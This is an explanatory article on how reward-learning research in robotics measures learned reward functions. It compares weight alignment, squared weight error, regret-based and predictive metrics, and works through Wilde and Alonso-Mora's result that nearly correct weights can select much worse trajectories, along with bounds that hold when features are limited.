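# Parameter-based and reward-based metrics as indicators of policy quality in reinforcement learning

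## What the metrics measure

In reinforcement learning, an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects as much reward as possible. A programmer usually writes the reward function, which scores how good an outcome is. This is hard for many tasks. Someone who wants a robot to carry dishes carefully but not too slowly can seldom say how many extra seconds a lower risk of collision is worth. Reward learning, a branch of machine learning and robotics, instead estimates the reward function from a person's actions or answers.

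Researchers then judge the estimate, mostly in one of two ways. Parameter-based metrics compare the parameters of the learned reward function with those of the true one. Reward-based metrics add up the reward that behaviour resulting from the learned function earns under the true function. In *Do we use the Right Measure?*, a paper from the 2022 Conference on Robot Learning, Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) reviewed both kinds and argued that either can be a poor indicator of how good the learned behaviour is. Their argument depends on what each metric includes and leaves out.

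### Trajectories, features and weights

A planning instance is one concrete task: a start, some goals, constraints and surroundings. Within it the robot can carry out many trajectories, each a sequence of states and actions. A feature function gives a trajectory a number, such as its length or its closeness to people. In a route-planning task from *CRED* (2026), which presents a method for choosing what to ask a user, the features are the length of the path and the share of it that runs over each type of terrain, such as asphalt, grass or brick. With n features, a trajectory T has a feature vector φ(T), and its reward is a weighted sum:

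$$R(T, w) = w \cdot \phi(T) = w_1\phi_1(T) + \dots + w_n\phi_n(T)$$

The weights w set how much each feature counts toward the reward. The user's true weights, which the robot does not have, are w\*, and the weights it has learned are w′. A planner takes a weight vector and returns the trajectory with the highest reward under it. It returns T\*, the trajectory the user would most like, when given w\*, and T′, the trajectory the user gets, when given w′. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) represents the planner as a function from weights to trajectories.

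*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) justifies using a weighted sum of features by repeating Ng and Russell's argument from 2000 that linear rewards keep the computation feasible and that the features can contain whatever is nonlinear. Linearity also gives preferences a simple geometric form. If the user prefers trajectory P to trajectory Q, then w\* · (φ(P) − φ(Q)) ≥ 0, so a single error-free answer rules out every weight vector on one side of a plane, and a series of answers shrinks the region of weights that remain possible.

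Assuming that the reward is linear limits where weight-based metrics apply. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, taught a robot arm a version of mini-golf with eight targets. A linear reward for this task would need several features, such as the distance to each target, while a nonlinear one can use just two, the speed and angle of the shot. They therefore modelled the reward with a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model of functions. It has no short list of weights, so metrics that compare weights are undefined for such a reward.

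A robot can learn from several kinds of input, most obviously demonstrations. But Bıyık (2022) points out in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* that people's demonstrations on robots are often poor, because robots are hard to steer and people have cognitive limits. Much of the work in this field instead uses comparisons, in which the robot shows two trajectories and the user picks one. Because each choice carries at most one bit of information, many papers focus on selecting good questions, and they need metrics to compare selection methods.

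### Simulated users

Researchers cannot observe a real person's weights, so they use simulated answers to measure how far an estimate is from the truth. They draw a weight vector at random, treat it as the true weights w\*, generate answers from it, run the learning algorithm on those answers and compare the result with w\*.

The answers usually contain noise. A common rule makes the probability of choosing a trajectory proportional to the exponential of its reward, so that for two trajectories P and Q

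$$\Pr(\text{user picks } P) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(P, w^*) - R(Q, w^*))}}$$

A simulated user's answer is nearly certain when the gap in reward is large and close to random when it is small. Studies differ in how many users they simulate and how they construct them. Wilde and colleagues drew 71 weight vectors and ran each with four settings of how readily the user gives an extreme answer, for a total of 284 runs per method. To make its ten users differ from one another, *CRED* clustered 1,000 random weight vectors and used the cluster centres as the users.

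Simulating users makes the metrics computable, but it also builds the modelling assumptions into the test. A perfect score shows only that the algorithm recovered a simulated user's preferences. Wilde and colleagues note that real users may care about features missing from the robot's model, or may not follow a linear reward at all.

### Parameter-based metrics

Weight alignment is the cosine of the angle between the learned and the true weight vectors:

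$$\alpha(w', w^*) = \frac{w' \cdot w^*}{\lVert w' \rVert \, \lVert w^* \rVert}$$

Alignment equals 1 when the two weight vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. It ignores their length, which is appropriate because doubling every weight doesn't change the ranking of trajectories. But many set-ups allow only non-negative weights, and then alignment cannot fall below 0 and is often far above it. For example, if a user's weights are (.5, .5), the worst possible non-negative estimate drops one feature altogether, such as (1, 0), and still has an alignment of .71.

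Mean squared weight error averages the squared differences between corresponding weights:

$$\text{MSE}(w', w^*) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w'_i - w^*_i)^2$$

*Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) uses "mean squared error" for the sum of the squared errors, without dividing by the number of weights. Unlike alignment, mean squared error changes with the length of the vectors. If a user's true weights are (.5, .5), an estimate of (1, 1) makes the planner choose exactly the right trajectories, but its mean squared error is .25. The metric is therefore meaningful only after the researcher has fixed a scale, for example by making the weights sum to 1.

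Many algorithms end with a probability distribution over weights instead of a single estimate, so one can compute either the alignment of the average weight vector or the average of the alignments. Mirenzi and Admoni (2027), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, use the second, which has the advantage of reflecting how uncertain the learner still is. Suppose the learner starts with every direction equally likely, and one comparison rules out all directions more than 90 degrees from the true one. The average of the remaining directions matches the true direction, so its alignment is 1, although half of all directions are still possible. With nine features, as in their experiment with human teachers, the average of the alignments would be only about .27.

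Both parameter-based metrics require w\*, and neither uses the planner or a planning instance. Wilde and colleagues therefore call alignment "global", as there are no separate training and test alignments. If alignment is exactly 1, the robot can find a best trajectory in every instance that has the same features. If alignment is below 1, it does not directly indicate how much reward the robot collects, and Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that the loss is unbounded in the worst case.

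### Reward-based metrics

The most direct metric is the returned reward, R(T′, w\*). To compute it, the planner optimises a trajectory T′ for the learned weights, and T′ is then scored with the true weights, w\*. The returned reward is hard to interpret by itself, because a value of −5.92 could be good or bad depending on what was achievable. The other reward-based metrics compare it with the reward of the best available trajectory.

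$$\text{relative reward} = \frac{R(T', w^*)}{R(T^*, w^*)} \qquad \text{absolute regret} = R(T^*, w^*) - R(T', w^*)$$

Relative regret is 1 minus the relative reward. When all rewards are negative, as they are when the features are costs, inverting the fraction keeps 1 as the best value. When rewards can be positive or negative, the ratio needs some normalisation first.

Relative reward is a ratio and absolute regret is a difference, so they respond differently to changes that have no effect on behaviour. Doubling the user's weights doubles the regret but leaves the relative reward unchanged. Adding a constant to the reward of every trajectory changes the relative reward but not the regret. If the best trajectory earns 2 and the chosen one earns 1, the relative reward is .5 and the regret is 1. Adding 100 to both raises the relative reward to .99, while the regret is still 1. A relative reward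 of .95 in two different tasks therefore need not be an equally good result in both.

Computing any of these numbers requires the true weights, a planner and a specific planning instance. The last requirement limits what they measure. Wilde and Alonso-Mora give the example of a robot that learns to carry dishes in one kitchen, with trajectory length and risk of collision as its features. Its regret measures how well it handles that task in that kitchen, but gives no direct information about its performance in a different one.

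### Predictive metrics

A third class does without the true weights. The researcher holds back some of the user's answers and checks how well the learned reward predicts them. Prediction accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the trajectory with the higher learned reward is the one the user chose. Log-likelihood also takes into account how confident the predictions were:

$$\text{log-likelihood} = \log \, \mathbb{E}_{w \mid D}\left[\Pr(D_{\text{val}} \mid w)\right]$$

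Here D is the data the robot learned from, D_val is the held-out answers, and the expectation is an average over the weights that remain plausible after learning.

These metrics require only users' answers, so they work with real people. Wilde and colleagues had each participant in their user studies give ten extra answers to calculate them. For prediction accuracy, Wilde and Alonso-Mora cite the mini-golf work of Bıyık and colleagues. However, the results depend on which comparisons are in the validation set and reflect the robot's behaviour only indirectly. Log-likelihood also penalises bad predictions only slightly when user responses are very noisy, because the model then gives almost any answer a reasonable probability.

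| Metric | Class | Requires | Depends on the planning instance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight alignment | parameter-based | true weights | no |
| Mean squared weight error | parameter-based | true weights, a common scale | no |
| Returned reward | reward-based | true weights, planner | yes |
| Relative reward, relative regret | reward-based | true weights, planner, best trajectory | yes |
| Absolute regret | reward-based | true weights, planner, best trajectory | yes |
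| Prediction accuracy | predictive | held-out answers | through the trajectories compared |
| Log-likelihood | predictive | held-out answers, a model of the user's noise | through the trajectories compared |

### The Dubins-path example

Wilde and Alonso-Mora illustrate the differences with a small motion-planning task. A robot moves across a plane at constant speed along Dubins paths, which consist of circular arcs and straight lines and suit a vehicle with a limited turning circle. The planner can choose the turning radius within bounds. The two features are the length of the path and the integral of its squared jerk. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and here it represents discomfort or risk. Both features are costs, so they have a minus sign in the reward, and all rewards are negative.

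The user has weights (.5, .5). There are two estimates: w_A = (.4, .6), which puts too much weight on smoothness, and w_B = (.6, .4), which puts too much on length. For the first, the alignment is

$$\frac{.4 \times .5 + .6 \times .5}{\sqrt{.52} \times \sqrt{.5}} \approx \frac{.5}{.51} \approx .98$$

which corresponds to an angle of about 11 degrees. Swapping the two weights changes nothing in this sum, so w_B has the same alignment. The mean squared error is .01 for both. As far as the parameter-based metrics go, the two estimates are equally good.

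Wilde and Alonso-Mora then ran the planner in two instances that differ in where the goal lies.

| Instance | Weights used | Alignment | MSE | Returned reward | Relative reward | Absolute regret | Relative regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true (.5, .5) | 1 | 0 | −5.84 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | w_A (.4, .6) | .98 | .01 | −5.92 | .99 | .08 | .01 |
| 1 | w_B (.6, .4) | .98 | .01 | −6.36 | .92 | .52 | .08 |
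| 2 | true (.5, .5) | 1 | 0 | −3.39 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | w_A (.4, .6) | .98 | .01 | −3.56 | .95 | .17 | .05 |
| 2 | w_B (.6, .4) | .98 | .01 | −3.39 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Four entries here differ from the published table. The published table gives w_B a relative reward of .1 in the second instance, which must be a misprint for 1, because the same row has a regret of 0 and a reward equal to the best. In both instances, it lists a squared error of .01 for the true weights measured against themselves, which must be 0. It also gives w_A a relative reward of .98 in the first instance, while the printed rewards give 5.84/5.92, or .986, probably because of rounding.

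In the first instance, w_B loses more than six times as much reward as w_A, although their alignment is identical. In the second, w_B leads to a trajectory as good as the user's favourite, while w_A loses some reward. A developer who tested only on the first instance would have kept w_A because its regret was lower. Reward-based metrics can therefore favour weights that do worse in other instances. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that, in the worst case, a high relative reward in training does not guarantee a relative reward above 0 in a test.

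This example is mild. Its largest loss is .52, about 9 per cent of the size of the best achievable reward (−5.84), and the two estimates were bound to tie on alignment because they are mirror images around the true weights. The example shows that the metrics can fail to put two estimates in the right order, but it does not show how large the loss can get.

The published rewards are also enough to calculate prediction accuracy, which Wilde and Alonso-Mora leave out of the example. If the validation set is the three pairs formed from the first instance's trajectories, T\*, T_A and T_B, and the user answers without noise, w_A predicts two of the three answers correctly and w_B predicts one. T_A is optimal under w_A, so w_A wrongly ranks it above T\* and correctly ranks it above T_B. w_A also correctly ranks T\* above T_B. The true weights lie exactly halfway between the two estimates, so w_A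 = 2w\* − w_B. The advantage of T\* over T_B is .52 under w\* and at most 0 under w_B, where T_B is optimal, so it is at least 2 × .52 = 1.04 under w_A. By the same reasoning, w_B is correct only on T\* against T_A.

In the second instance, T_B earns the same reward as T\*. Treating those two as one path leaves a single pair, T\* against T_A, which w_B ranks correctly and w_A does not. So the more accurate of the two weights changes between the instances, just as the one with lower regret does. With so few pairs, the accuracy score is also sensitive to noise. Under the noisy choice rule above, a simulated user comparing T\* with T_A in the first instance would pick the better path only 52 per cent of the time. Log-likelihood cannot be calculated from the published rewards because it depends on the size of the learned gaps and on the noise model.

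### Alignment and regret side by side

Current papers still report both kinds of metric. In *Improving through Interaction*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe alignment and regret as complementary, citing Wilde and Alonso-Mora. They compared three ways of choosing which robot behaviours a user should rank: Infogain, which picks the most informative set; CMA-ES, an evolutionary search that moves towards behaviours the user ranked highly; and CMA-ES-IG, their combination of the two. One experiment used 100 simulated users, 30 rounds of ranking and between 4 and 32 features. Another used four simulated tasks, from driving to the design of a robot's voice.

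In all eight settings, average alignment and average regret put the three algorithms in the same order. This supports using alignment, at least for ranking algorithms over many users, where unusual cases can average out. The sizes of the differences agree much less well. With 8 features, CMA-ES and Infogain have practically the same alignment, .847 and .849, but their regrets are .413 and .332. The standard errors on these regrets are about .04 each, and Dennler and colleagues found no significant difference between the two there. In the voice task, alignment falls only from .815 for CMA-ES to .801 for CMA-ES-IG, while regret rises from .033 to .082.

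The two metrics also have different units, which makes it awkward to apply a common standard to both. To test whether their method was no worse than the others on these four tasks, Dennler and colleagues allowed a margin of .03 on both alignment and regret. That margin is small for alignment, but in the voice task it is nearly twice Infogain's regret of .017.

In a paper for a May 2027 conference, Mirenzi and Admoni reported an effect that was statistically significant on alignment but not on regret. They had 101 people teach a simulated robot to set a table, taking turns with a simulated teacher whose lessons the participants could not watch. Each participant saw a picture of the correct arrangement, so the true weights were available even though the teachers were human. In some rounds the robot first displayed something it had already learned, chosen either to summarize its own beliefs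 or to correct what the teacher probably believed about it. The corrections led to slightly but significantly higher final alignment than the summaries (p = .018). Their advantage on regret was even smaller and not significant (p = .476).

The corrections did better than the summaries on alignment, but the regret results were inconclusive. Part of this difference may come from what each metric includes. The alignment figure describes the robot at the end of the session, after both teachers had finished, while the regret figure adds up only the reductions in regret made during the participant's own rounds.

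## Why nearly correct weights can select a much worse trajectory

In the Dubins example, an estimate with an alignment of .98 lost at most .52 of reward. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that no alignment short of 1 puts a ceiling on this loss. Their Theorem 1 takes a user with weights w\* and an estimate w′ such that, for some δ < 1,

$$\delta \le \alpha(w', w^*) < 1$$

By the theorem, the difference in true reward, R(T\*, w\*) − R(T′, w\*), is then unbounded. This holds for any δ below 1, so it applies to an alignment of .9999 as well as one of .98.

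The wording leaves out the planning instance, but the result only makes sense across instances. In a single instance with finitely many trajectories, the loss cannot exceed the gap in true reward between the best and worst trajectories, which Wilde and colleagues call the maximum reward gap in their work on slider answers. "Unbounded" therefore means that for any given loss, there is some instance in which the estimate leads to a loss at least that large.

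Wilde and Alonso-Mora add that the same proof applies to mean squared weight error. Both this extension and the metric itself require a fixed scale for the weights.

### A construction with two trajectories

Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove the theorem in a supplement. The separate construction below, worked out here from the definitions, is enough to prove it.

Suppose the planner can choose between only two trajectories, P and Q, each with two features. M is any positive number. The true weights are (.5, .5) and the learned weights are (.4, .6), as in the Dubins example.

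| Trajectory | Features | Score under true weights | Score under learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (11M, 0) | 5.5M | 4.4M |
| Q | (0, 9M) | 4.5M | 5.4M |

The user prefers P but the planner picks Q, so the user loses 5.5M − 4.5M = M units of reward. That loss is 1 unit when M = 1 and a million when M = 1,000,000, but the alignment is .98 either way because the weights are the same.

The general case works the same way for any two weight vectors that point in different directions. Scale both to length 1, which changes neither their alignment nor the planner's choice, and call the true vector u and the learned one v. Then u · u = v · v = 1, and u · v is the alignment α. Let the planner choose between a trajectory whose features are all zero and a trajectory S with features M(v − u). The zero trajectory scores 0 under any weights. S scores

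$$u \cdot M(v-u) = -M(1-\alpha) \quad \text{under the true weights,}$$

$$v \cdot M(v-u) = M(1-\alpha) \quad \text{under the learned weights.}$$

The planner picks S because its learned score is positive, and the user loses M(1 − α). A loss of L requires M = L/(1 − α). For a loss of 1, M is about 50 at an alignment of .98 and 10,000 at .9999. The construction fails only when the alignment is exactly 1, because v − u is then zero and the two trajectories have the same features.

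If the weights are non-negative, v − u has at least one negative entry, but features such as lengths and counts cannot be negative. Adding the same amounts to the features of both trajectories removes the negative feature values. Under any given weights, this raises both scores equally, so neither the choice nor the loss changes. The construction does need features that can differ by arbitrarily large amounts, so limits on the features limit the loss.

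### Why the planner's choice jumps

A planner only has to decide which trajectory scores highest, so its output stays the same until the ranking at the top changes. P and Q tie when

$$w \cdot (\phi(P) - \phi(Q)) = 0$$

In the construction, this means 11w₁ = 9w₂. If the weights sum to 1, P and Q tie at w₁ = .45. An estimate selects P if its w₁ is larger than this and Q if it is smaller.

| Learned weights | Alignment with (.5, .5) | Choice | Loss |
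|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | .71 | P | 0 |
| (.6, .4) | .98 | P | 0 |
| (.46, .54) | .997 | P | 0 |
| (.44, .56) | .993 | Q | M |
| (.4, .6) | .98 | Q | M |
| (0, 1) | .71 | Q | M |

The estimate (1, 0) ignores the second feature, yet it gets the user the best trajectory. The estimate (.44, .56) is off by .06 on each weight and loses as much as an estimate that ignores the first feature. In this instance, the loss depends on which side of the boundary the estimate falls on, which alignment doesn't measure.

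M has no effect on where the boundary lies, because multiplying both feature vectors by the same number leaves the tie in place. It does affect how much the user loses when the estimate crosses the boundary:

$$w^* \cdot (\phi(P) - \phi(Q)) = (\text{distance from } w^* \text{ to the boundary}) \times \lVert \phi(P) - \phi(Q) \rVert$$

The distance is about .07 and the feature vectors are about 14.2M apart, which gives a loss of about M. A slightly wrong estimate can cross only boundaries that pass close to the true weights, so the distance is small. For the loss to be large, the two trajectories must therefore have very different features, with advantages that nearly cancel.

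Route planning in factories and warehouses involves choices of this kind. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2019), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions*, let a user mark zones that a robot should avoid, and express each rule's weight as travel time. The planner works on a graph, and a feature counts the edges of a marked zone that the route crosses. In an invented example, a shortcut crosses 2 such edges and takes 40 seconds, while a detour crosses none and takes 60. The routes tie if each crossing counts as 10 seconds. If the user's true figure is 11 and the robot has learned 9, the robot takes the shortcut, which for the user is equivalent to 62 seconds of travel instead of 60. With travel time counted as a feature of weight 1, the alignment between the true and learned weights is .9998.

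A loss of 2 seconds is trivial. But if the task is a hundred times larger, with 200 crossings and routes of 4,000 and 6,000 seconds, the same two weight vectors produce a loss equivalent to 200 seconds. So M can have a practical meaning, as the size of the task.

### The score is continuous, but the reward is not

The planner's own score changes gradually across the boundary, because P and Q both score 4.95M at w₁ = .45. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes the general pattern for policies with several objectives. Each policy's weighted value is a linear function of the weights, and the best achievable value is the upper surface of all these functions, which is piecewise linear and convex. Crossing a crease in that surface changes which policy is best, but the surface's height stays continuous. Policies that lie below the surface for all weights are never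 chosen and cause no jumps.

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses the same contrast for Markov decision processes, the standard model of step-by-step decisions in reinforcement learning. If the reward for every state and action changes by at most ε, the optimal value of each action changes by at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. With γ = .9, reward changes of up to .01 shift these values by no more than .1. But where two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can switch the optimal policy from one to the other. Xu focuses mainly on language models, where many different answers can earn nearly the same reward.

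Xu's bound guarantees that small errors in the reward have small effects on value. This is consistent with Theorem 1 because Xu measures error in units of reward, while alignment measures only the direction of the weights. In the two-trajectory construction, each weight is off by .1, but the features multiply this error, so the scores the planner uses are off by 1.1M for P and .9M for Q.

Xu also proves that entropy regularization, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices random, makes the policy change continuously with the reward instead of jumping, but also makes it more random. In the construction, suppose the planner picks each trajectory with a probability proportional to exp(score/M), instead of always picking the best. With the learned weights it now picks Q 73 per cent of the time and loses .73M on average, where before it lost M. But with exactly the right weights it still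 picks Q 27 per cent of the time and loses .27M, where before it lost nothing. The divisor also has to grow with the features. If it stays fixed while M increases, the planner's choice becomes nearly deterministic again and the average loss with the learned weights approaches M. With either divisor, that loss still grows without limit as M increases.

### Linear in the true weights, a step function in the learned ones

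Wilde and Alonso-Mora point out that the returned reward, w\* · φ(T′), depends differently on the true weights w\* and the learned weights w′. A fixed estimate w′ also fixes the trajectory T′, so the reward is linear in the user's true weights. The learned weights affect the reward only by selecting T′. For a fixed user and a finite trajectory set, the reward is therefore a piecewise constant function of w′. It is constant within each equivalence region, a set of weights that all make the same trajectory optimal, and steps up or down at the boundaries between regions.

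In the construction, an estimate of (.4, .6) always yields Q. With this estimate, the regret grows steadily from 0 to M as the user's first weight rises from .45 to .5 and the second falls to match. If the user's weights instead stay at (.5, .5) and the estimate's first weight falls from .5 to .4, the regret is 0 until that weight reaches .45 and M from there on. A smooth plot of regret against the user's weights therefore doesn't imply that regret varies smoothly with the estimate.

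The steps are easiest to see with a finite set of trajectories, but they can also occur when a robot moves in continuous space. Wilde and Alonso-Mora describe an obstacle between a robot and its goal. Over a range of weights, the planner returns the tightest feasible path along the longer way round. Once the weight on path length is high enough, the planner switches to the other side of the obstacle. There are infinitely many paths, but the path can't shift gradually from one side to the other. They also plotted the collected reward against the learned weights for five users in the two Dubins instances, where the robot can choose its turning radius from a continuous range. The curves were non-linear and could jump.

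In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) found a similar pattern in a driving simulator with continuous states and actions. They drew 3,000 random weight vectors and calculated the weight error (a rescaled version of alignment) and the path error (the relative excess cost of the resulting path for the user) for each. The weight errors were spread evenly, while the path errors took nearly discrete values. This is only one driving task, but the field uses it often, and nobody designed it to produce jumps.

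The theorem does not require jumps. A planner that could reach every feature vector within a distance M of zero would choose Mu for true weights u and Mv for learned weights v, where both weight vectors have length 1. Its choice would move smoothly as the weights changed, but the loss would be M(1 − α), which also grows without limit as M increases. At an alignment of .98, this planner loses only about 2 per cent of the best achievable reward, while the choice between P and Q loses 18 per cent. The loss is unbounded because the features can be arbitrarily large, and the jump between P and Q makes it larger for a given alignment.

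### The same problem in operations research

The mismatch that Wilde and Alonso-Mora describe in robotics appears wherever someone estimates the coefficients of an objective and then optimises it. In *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017) study companies that predict quantities such as travel times and then feed them to a route planner. Companies usually train the prediction model to minimise squared error. Elmachtoub and Grigas propose judging it by decision error, which is the true cost of the decision that the prediction leads to, minus the cost of the best decision. This is absolute regret with costs in place of rewards.

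They also note that predicting too high and predicting too low can affect a road network very differently. Similarly, the estimates (.6, .4) and (.4, .6) have equal squared errors, but only one of them picks the wrong trajectory.

Decision error is more relevant, but it is hard to train on because it can be non-convex and discontinuous in the predictions. In one special case, it reduces to counting each prediction as right or wrong. Where the decision error is flat, a small change to the prediction does not affect it, so an algorithm that improves by small steps has no direction to follow. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore derive a convex substitute, the SPO+ loss. In their experiments on shortest paths, its advantage over standard methods generally grew as the prediction model became less able to represent the true relationship. This makes sense, since the right coefficients lead to the right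 decision anyway, and when some error is unavoidable, it is better for the error to fall where it does not change the decision.

### What Theorem 1 leaves open

The theorem is about absolute loss. In the construction, the relative reward is 4.5M/5.5M, or .82, for every M. When M is the size of the job, as in the warehouse example, the user really does lose a hundred times as much. But if M is only a change of units, the loss grows only because the numbers do. For example, measuring path length in millimetres instead of metres multiplies that feature by 1,000. If every feature grows by the same factor, so does the regret, although the robot behaves as before.

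Relative reward can also be very low when the estimated weights are nearly correct. Suppose the true weights are (.9, .1) and the estimate is (1, 0), which drops the less important feature and has an alignment of .99. If two trajectories have features (1, 0) and (0, 900), their true rewards are .9 and 90, but their estimated rewards are 1 and 0, so the planner picks the first. The relative reward is .01, and replacing 900 with a larger number can bring it arbitrarily close to 0. It can fall this far because the estimate gives no weight to a feature the user cares about. The estimate (.4, .6) gives weight to both features, so its relative reward cannot fall nearly as far when the features are non-negative.

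The theorem also relies on choosing the instance after the two weight vectors. In the general construction, the features of S are a multiple of v − u, so the instance is tailored to the exact error in the estimate. A developer usually starts with the robot's task and then learns an estimate of the weights. If the task has finitely many trajectories and a single best one, any alignment above some threshold below 1 guarantees no loss. In the choice between P and Q, that threshold is about .995, regardless of M. However, the threshold depends on the instance and on the user's weights, which the developer does not have.

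The theorem also does not establish how often bad instances occur. For a rough estimate, suppose the difference between the features of two trajectories is equally likely to point in any direction. Two weight vectors then rank the trajectories differently with a probability equal to the angle between the vectors divided by 180 degrees. At an alignment of .98, or about 11 degrees, this happens for about 6 per cent of pairs. With two features and positive weights, one trajectory is better on both features in half of the pairs, so the rankings can differ only in the half that involve a trade-off, where the rate is about 13 per cent. Many of the pairs ranked differently would be near ties that matter little to the user. But a planner compares far more than two trajectories, and the available ones do not differ in random directions, so the rate in a real task could be higher or lower.

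Wilde and Alonso-Mora acknowledge that they do not identify which feature functions make the problem worse or allow a tighter bound. They also say that their planning problems are relatively simple, so it is unclear how severe the problem is in more complex or real-world settings. In their experiments, the relation between alignment and relative reward ranged from roughly linear to practically absent, depending on the user and the instance.

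## How features and available trajectories limit the loss

Theorem 1 requires trajectories whose features can differ by arbitrarily large amounts. In real tasks, these differences are usually limited because environments such as kitchens and warehouses are finite. When they are limited, alignment bounds the loss.

### Bounded features

The following bound is worked out here from the definitions. Regret is w\* · (φ(T\*) − φ(T′)). The planner chose T′ because it scores at least as high as T\* under the learned weights, so w′ · (φ(T\*) − φ(T′)) is zero or negative. Subtracting it from the regret can only make the total larger:

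$$\text{regret} \le (w^* - w') \cdot (\phi(T^*) - \phi(T'))$$

In the two-trajectory construction, the right-hand side of the inequality is .1 × 11M + .1 × 9M = 2M, while the actual loss is M. The inequality overstates the loss by Q's margin over P under the learned weights.

Now scale the true weights to length 1, and let D be the diameter of the feature set, meaning the largest distance between two of its feature vectors. A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so the regret is at most ‖w\* − w′‖ × D. The length of w′ has no effect on the planner, so w′ can also be rescaled to bring it as close to w\* as possible. If the alignment α is not negative, the remaining distance is the sine of the angle between the two vectors, which gives

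$$\text{regret} \le D\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}$$

| Alignment | Angle | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|
| .95 | 18° | .31D |
| .98 | 11° | .20D |
| .99 | 8° | .14D |
| .999 | 2.6° | .045D |

No smaller bound holds for every feature set. If the feature vectors of two trajectories are a distance D apart and their difference is perpendicular to the learned weights, the two trajectories score equally under those weights. A slight change can then make the planner choose the wrong one, with a loss arbitrarily close to D√(1 − α²). For P and Q, with D about 14.2M and true weights of length 0.71, the bound is 1.97M.

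The upper bound on the loss falls slowly as the estimate improves. Raising the alignment from .98 to .995 only halves it. The bound applies to absolute loss, so a user can still lose everything at stake. In the example with the tie, the robot picks the worse of the only two available trajectories.

T\* and T′ are each optimal for some permitted weights, so trajectories that no permitted weights would select don't affect D. For example, a route through a shelf may have enormous costs, but it doesn't raise the upper limit on the loss if the planner would never return it.

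### Round and cornered feature sets

How far the loss stays below the ceiling depends on the shape of the feature set. For the smoothest shape, the ball from the previous section, the regret is exactly ρ(1 − α) when the radius is ρ and the true weights have length 1. Alignment is then a perfect indicator, because it determines the regret and a higher alignment always means a lower regret. At an alignment of .98, the regret is only .01D, a twentieth of the ceiling.

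A finite trajectory set gives a polytope, which is a polygon generalized to any number of dimensions, and the planner picks one of its corners. Suppose six trajectories lie at the corners of a regular hexagon, each at a distance ρ from the centre, and the user's weights point at one corner. The regret is 0 for every estimate within 30 degrees of those weights, which is an alignment above .87. Beyond that angle, the regret jumps to .5ρ. On a circle of the same radius, it would rise gradually, reaching .13ρ at 30 degrees. With 24 corners, the planner switches to the next corner at 7.5 degrees, and the regret jumps to only .034ρ. Alignment therefore becomes a better guide to regret as the planner gets more intermediate options.

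Adding trajectories does not necessarily add corners, though. In *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization*, Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2023) planned paths around two obstacles, trading length against closeness to the obstacles. A path is Pareto-optimal if no feature can improve without another getting worse. A weighted sum found only a few of these paths. No choice of weights could find the rest, because a weighted sum reaches only the trade-offs on the convex hull, the outer surface of the feature set.

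A small invented example has the same gap. Three trajectories have costs (1, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 1). For any weights that sum to 1, at least one of the outer two has a weighted sum of at most 5.5, while the middle one always has 6. The planner therefore switches directly between the extremes as the weights change. Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora propose scoring a trajectory by its largest weighted cost instead of the sum. With equal weights, the middle trajectory then scores 3 and the others 5, so the planner chooses it. However, this assumes a different model of the user, and they prove that it makes finding the best path on a graph NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

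### Regret as the error of a tangent line

The smooth and cornered cases can both be described with a function from *Error-Bounded Approximation of Pareto Fronts in Robot Planning Problems* (Botros, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2022). The paper works with costs and defines u(w) as the lowest cost that any trajectory achieves under the weights w. With two features and weights that sum to 1, each trajectory's cost is again a straight line when plotted against one of the weights, and u is the lower edge of these lines, a concave arch.

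The line for T′ is tangent to the arch at w′, where T′ is the lowest-cost trajectory, and lies on or above the arch everywhere else. For a user with weights w\*, the cost of T′ is the height of this line at w\*, while the best trajectory would have cost u(w\*). Regret therefore equals the error from using the tangent at w′ to predict u(w\*).

Suppose a robot has a single setting x, which can be any positive number, and its path has length x and discomfort 1/x. The weighted sum w₁x + w₂/x is smallest at x = √(w₂/w₁), where it equals u(w) = 2√(w₁w₂). For the estimate (.4, .6), the robot sets x to 1.22. For a user with weights (.5, .5), this setting gives a sum of 1.021, compared with a minimum of 1, so the regret is .021.

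Where the best achievable return varies smoothly with the reward weights, the loss grows roughly with the square of the error in the weights, so halving a small error quarters the loss, as it does on the ball. With a finite set of trajectories, the best achievable return has kinks, and beyond a kink the loss grows in proportion to the distance. The general upper bound on the loss has to allow for kinks, so halving the angle between the true and estimated weights only halves the bound.

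The arch in this example is vertical at both ends because one feature grows without limit there, so the tangents become arbitrarily steep and no longer limit the loss. Suppose a user's weights are (.9, .1) and the estimate is (.9999, .0001), which gives an alignment of .994. The robot sets x to .01, and the weighted sum of features under the user's weights is about 10, when .6 was possible. Moving the estimate still closer to (1, 0) raises the loss without limit but hardly changes the alignment. Botros and colleagues assume that the features of optimal trajectories are bounded, which excludes such cases if a single bound has to cover all weights. Like D, the assumption concerns only trajectories that the planner might return.

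They also prove that, for a fixed estimate, regret is a convex function of the user's weights. Error-free comparisons narrow those weights down to a region with flat sides, and a convex function on such a region is largest at one of the corners. A developer can therefore find the largest regret still possible in a given planning instance by running the planner at each corner. This requires neither the true weights nor an alignment figure, although the number of corners can grow quickly with the number of features.

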